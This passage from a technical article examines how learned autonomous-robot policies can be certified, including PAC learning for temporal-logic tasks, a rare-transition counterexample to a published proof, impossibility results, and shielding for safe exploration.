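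In 2026, Topcu told The Daily Texan, the university's student newspaper, that current certification works like a final exam with a fixed checklist. The Oden Institute's *Ufuk Topcu on the Future of Trustworthy Autonomy* (2026) quotes him as saying that the central question is what people currently know about a system's behaviour, under what conditions and with what confidence. Topcu's Center for Autonomy has also called for continuously updated safety standards for autonomous vehicles, according to its *KXAN Austin News Feature* (2026).

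Dynamic certification is still a research programme, and David Fridovich-Keil, a colleague of Topcu's, told The Daily Texan that "even what is possible is still an open question". Topcu leads a project on it for the US Department of Defense with researchers from six universities. Levy (2026) writes in *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* that the project does not propose a single tool or standard. The researchers plan to study shipboard firefighting and underwater mine clearance. They also want to know how guarantees weaken outside the conditions already tested, which the theorems on sampled conditions don't cover.

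Each recertification also adds another chance that a bound is wrong, as with separately estimated uncertainty sets. If engineers recertify a system every month for four years and want 99% confidence in all 48 bounds together, they need about 99.98% confidence each month. That takes a little less than twice as many draws as 99% confidence does, by the formula for draws without failures.

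## Learning a policy from experience and judging the result

In the methods described so far, the engineer collects data first and computes a policy afterwards. A robot on unfamiliar ground can do both at once, using its current policy to decide where to gather more data. Fu and Topcu designed an algorithm for this case, assuming that the states, actions and labels of the MDP are known but the transition probabilities are not. Their guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), with confidence 1 − δ and allowed error ε. The number of steps needed grows only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the problem.

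### Optimism about unknown states

The algorithm divides the states into known and unknown. A state becomes known once the robot has tried each of its actions often enough to estimate the transition probabilities within a set tolerance. The algorithm builds a product MDP from the known states and merges the unknown states into a single sink state, which the system can enter but never leave. It treats the sink as accepting, so reaching an unknown state is worth as much as completing the task.

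Suppose the hub from the earlier example is known, but A, B and the unsafe place are not. In this model a trip to A has a value of 1, because every place the robot could end up counts as success. Over many trips, the robot collects data about the places it reaches. At each stage, the algorithm follows the policy with the highest probability of reaching the sink or an accepting end component within T steps. It computes a new policy only when another state becomes known, so the number of updates is at most the number of states.

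This optimism makes a separate exploration rule unnecessary. Treating unknown states as successes can only raise a policy's computed value, and only through runs that enter the sink. If the current policy falls short of the best T-step value by more than α, the robot therefore enters an unknown state within T steps with probability at least α. A poor policy keeps producing new data until no unknown states are left. The idea comes from R-max, an algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz for maximising rewards.

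The final error has three parts of at most ε/3 each, one of which comes from the horizon T. Fu and Topcu choose T large enough that, under the optimal policy, the probability of entering an accepting end component within T steps is within ε/3 of the probability of ever entering one. For the robot at the hub, T = 4 is enough because the best policy either finishes in four steps or fails.

The other two parts come from the estimated probabilities. If each is within ε/(3NT) of its true value, where N is the number of states in the original MDP, then the T-step value of every policy is correct to within ε/3. To prove this, Fu and Topcu replace the true probabilities with the estimates one step at a time. Each replacement involves at most N possible next states and changes the value by at most ε/(3T), so T replacements change it by at most ε/3. This error counts twice, because the estimates may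 overrate the chosen policy and underrate the best one. (Fu and Topcu write ε for each part, so their theorem gives a total of 3ε.)

For a fixed T, the number of samples does not grow with the automaton, even though the product MDP does. The automaton's transitions are known and deterministic, so the robot has nothing to learn about them. A trip from the hub to A gives the same information regardless of which visits remain. The automaton's size, which can be doubly exponential, does affect the computing time. A longer task can still require more data if the robot needs a larger T to complete it.

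In *Probably Approximately Correct Learning in Stochastic Games with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2016), Wen and Topcu extended the approach to turn-based games in which the learner must satisfy a formula with probability 1 while collecting a nearly maximal discounted reward.

### Two experiments

Fu and Topcu first tested the algorithm on an MDP with eight states, where the task is to visit one particular state infinitely often. The highest possible probability of success from the initial state is 0.22445. They set T to 15 and the confidence to 95%.

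| Allowed error ε | Steps until all states were known | Computing time | Final probability of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 274,968 | 35.12 s | 0.22445 |
| 0.02 | 136,403 | 17.73 s | 0.22445 |
| 0.05 | 55,321 | 7.18 s | 0.22 |

With ε = 0.01, the policy was already optimal after 204,468 steps, but the algorithm could not confirm this until every state was known. With ε = 0.05, it returned a policy that fell short of the optimum by 0.00445, well within the allowed error.

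In the second experiment, a simulated robot repeatedly patrols three regions of a 10 by 10 grid in order while avoiding obstacles. It reaches the intended cell with a probability between 0.9 and 0.95 on pavement, but only between 0.75 and 0.8 on sand, with grass and gravel in between. With ε = 0.01 and T = 50, learning took 155,089 steps and 1,593 seconds, most of which went into finding end components. The final policy was optimal. The algorithm updated the policy only four times, once for each terrain, which suggests it pooled the data from all cells of the same type.

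In the table, halving ε roughly doubles the number of steps. It should quadruple the number, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. The likely cause is that the definition of a known state compares the tolerance with a multiple of the estimate's variance. The width of a confidence interval depends on the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance and is much larger than the variance when the variance is small.

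For ε = 0.01 in the eight-state example, the tolerance is 0.01/(3 × 8 × 15), or about 0.000028. A transition with probability 1/2 passes the published test after about 18,000 trials, but a 95% confidence interval that narrow requires about 1.2 billion. A corrected test would still need only a polynomial number of samples. However, the experiments used far too little data for the theorem to apply, and their good results mainly show how cautious its bounds are.

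### An exit too rare to observe

A more serious difficulty remains even with a corrected test. Suppose a robot must stay safe forever and has two actions at its starting point. Action a leaves it where it is, but has a one-in-a-million chance at each step of sending it into a trap. Action b takes it to a permanently safe place with probability 0.5 and into the trap otherwise. A robot that always chooses a will eventually fall into the trap, so its probability of staying safe forever is 0, compared with 0.5 if it chooses b.

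If the robot tries action a 274,968 times, the number of steps in the first experiment, it has about a 76% chance of never seeing the exit. If it never does, the estimated probability of staying put is exactly 1. The algorithm then classifies the starting point under action a as an accepting end component, assigns a value of 1 to the action and returns a policy that is certain to fail. With more trials, the same error can still occur for rarer exits. After a billion trials, there is a 99.9% chance that the robot has never seen an exit with a probability of one in a trillion.

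This error can occur even when T is small. The optimal policy chooses b and reaches its final outcome in one step, so T = 1 satisfies Fu and Topcu's condition. Their bound on the number of samples then has no term that grows as the exit becomes rarer.

The proof has a gap because it requires the learned model to have exactly the same possible transitions as the true one, which no finite number of trials can establish. Fu and Topcu assume that the transitions match once all states are known. Their rule for apparent self-loops, under which the robot sometimes restarts from a random state, only keeps the robot from getting stuck during learning.

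If the engineer tells the algorithm in advance that a can lead to the trap, which amounts to the same-support assumption, the algorithm correctly chooses b. The starting point under a is then not an end component, however small the estimated exit probability.

### Which formulas can be learned

In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), Yang, Littman and Carbin proved that the problem affects almost all of LTL. Without further assumptions about the environment, a PAC guarantee is possible only for finitary formulas, whose truth is settled after a fixed number of steps. "Safe now and at the next step" is finitary, unlike "always safe" and "eventually at the goal".

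Their proof uses two environments with two actions each. In the first environment, one action leads to the goal with probability p, the other leads to a trap with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. In the second, the actions swap roles. Until the learner sees one of these rare transitions, it can't tell the environments apart, and no way of choosing is right more than half the time in both. For confidence 1 − δ, the number of samples N must therefore satisfy

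N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05 and p equal to one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million samples. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of samples is enough for every environment. The bound holds even for a learner that can sample any state and action at will.

Yang and colleagues cover all other formulas by looking for a loop in each formula's automaton. If a formula isn't finitary, some run can satisfy it by staying on a loop forever but violate it by leaving for another loop, or the reverse. Making the exit from the first loop a rare transition recreates the two environments. In tests on 15 combinations of existing reward schemes and learning algorithms, the number of samples needed also rose as p fell.

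The result doesn't contradict a theorem that assumes more about the environment. Yang and colleagues say that Fu and Topcu's algorithm relies on such an assumption because it takes the time horizon as an input. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, instead say that it requires knowing which transitions are possible. The rare exit supports their description, since knowing that T = 1 doesn't help there.

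### Ways around the impossibility

Perez and colleagues use a different measure of time, the ε-recurrence time, in place of knowledge of the transitions. It is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has visited every state of some inescapable set twice. They take the largest such time over all memoryless policies in the product. For the robot with the rare exit and ε = 0.05, this is about three million steps, because a policy that always chooses action a takes that long to fall into the trap with 95% probability. The measure therefore accounts for the trap, which the optimal policy's horizon does not.

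Given this recurrence time or an upper bound on it, their algorithm returns a policy within 6ε of the best with confidence 1 − δ, using a number of samples polynomial in the recurrence time. That number can still be enormous. For the rare exit, with ε = 0.05 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 9 × 10¹⁶ trials of each state and action, although about three million trials of action a would reveal the exit with 95% probability.

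Even in Perez and colleagues' small grid example, with 12 product states and a recurrence time of 19, the formula gives about 71 million trials per state and action. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal. They conclude that the required number of trials may be needlessly large.

An engineer rarely knows the recurrence time. Perez and colleagues derive an upper bound from the smallest positive transition probability, but this bound can grow exponentially with the number of states. With ten states, a smallest probability of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 700 billion steps.

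In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) do without such prior knowledge but give up a guarantee that holds at a stated time. Their algorithm, for reaching a target set, works in stages. In stage k, it assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ, and it sets both the allowed error and the allowed chance of failure to 1/2ᵏ. It treats a loop as inescapable only after enough trials to have revealed any exit with a probability of at least 1/2ᵏ.

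The assumption eventually becomes true, at stage 20 for the one-in-a-million exit. The allowed error also eventually falls below the gap between the best policy and the next best, so only an optimal policy is good enough. The permitted
failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages return a wrong policy.

Nobody can tell from the data when the algorithm has produced its last wrong policy. On nine standard benchmarks, Palasamudram and colleagues found that the policies reached their final quality at stage 2 in the median case. On one of them, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the value began to converge only around stage 16. An engineer who doesn't already know the right answer would have to wait for the bounds to converge.

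*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) changes the task instead. In geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), each temporal operator expires with a fixed probability at every step, so "always safe" means "safe until the operator expires". This limits how much a small error in the model can change the value. With an expiry probability of 0.1, the operator lasts ten steps on average, and an error of 0.001 in the exit probability changes the value by at most about 0.01.

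Littman and colleagues also wanted a task description that, unlike a reward function, needs no adjustment for each environment. In their example, one route to a goal passes through a bad state once, while another avoids it but has some probability of getting stuck in a bad state forever. The second route is better if the aim is to reach the goal without ever touching a bad state. With a reward of 1 for the goal and a discount factor of 0.8, a penalty above 0.16 makes the robot choose the second route when the risk of getting stuck is 0.1. When the risk is 0.3, no penalty works, because a stuck robot incurs it again at every step, whereas under a GLTL formula only the first violation counts.

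Expiry changes the answer to the original question. For the robot with the rare exit, an expiry probability of 0.1 puts the value of a above 0.9999, while the value of b stays close to 0.5, so the learner chooses a. That choice is sensible for a ten-step mission but wrong for a permanent one. For b to have the higher value, the engineer would have to set the expiry probability below about one in a million, which requires knowing how rare the exit is.

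### Safety during learning

Fu and Topcu's theorem covers the policy that the algorithm returns, not what the robot does while learning. Their algorithm stops only when every state is known, including the unsafe ones, and until then it counts an unknown unsafe state as a success. For the robot at the hub, estimating the 0.9 probability that a trip to A avoids an accident to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 3,500 trips, of which about 350 end in an accident. This is acceptable in a simulator, where the robot can restart. Perez and colleagues bound the number of steps at which the current policy is more than 9ε below the best, but their bound grows with the cube of the recurrence time and doesn't rule out accidents.

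Shielding, which Topcu helped to develop, blocks unsafe actions from the first step. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes the shield before learning starts by solving a game in which the environment tries to force the system into an unsafe state. The solution gives the states from which the system can stay safe whatever the environment does, and the shield allows only actions that keep it in those states. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake long before the edge. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions or replaces the learner's chosen action only when it is unsafe. The model used to compute the shield can be coarse and needs no transition probabilities, but it must include everything the real environment might do. If it omits the rare exit, the shield allows a, but if it includes the exit, no shield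 can guarantee safety, because both a and b can lead to the trap. At the hub, where every trip carries some risk, a shield would make the robot wait forever.
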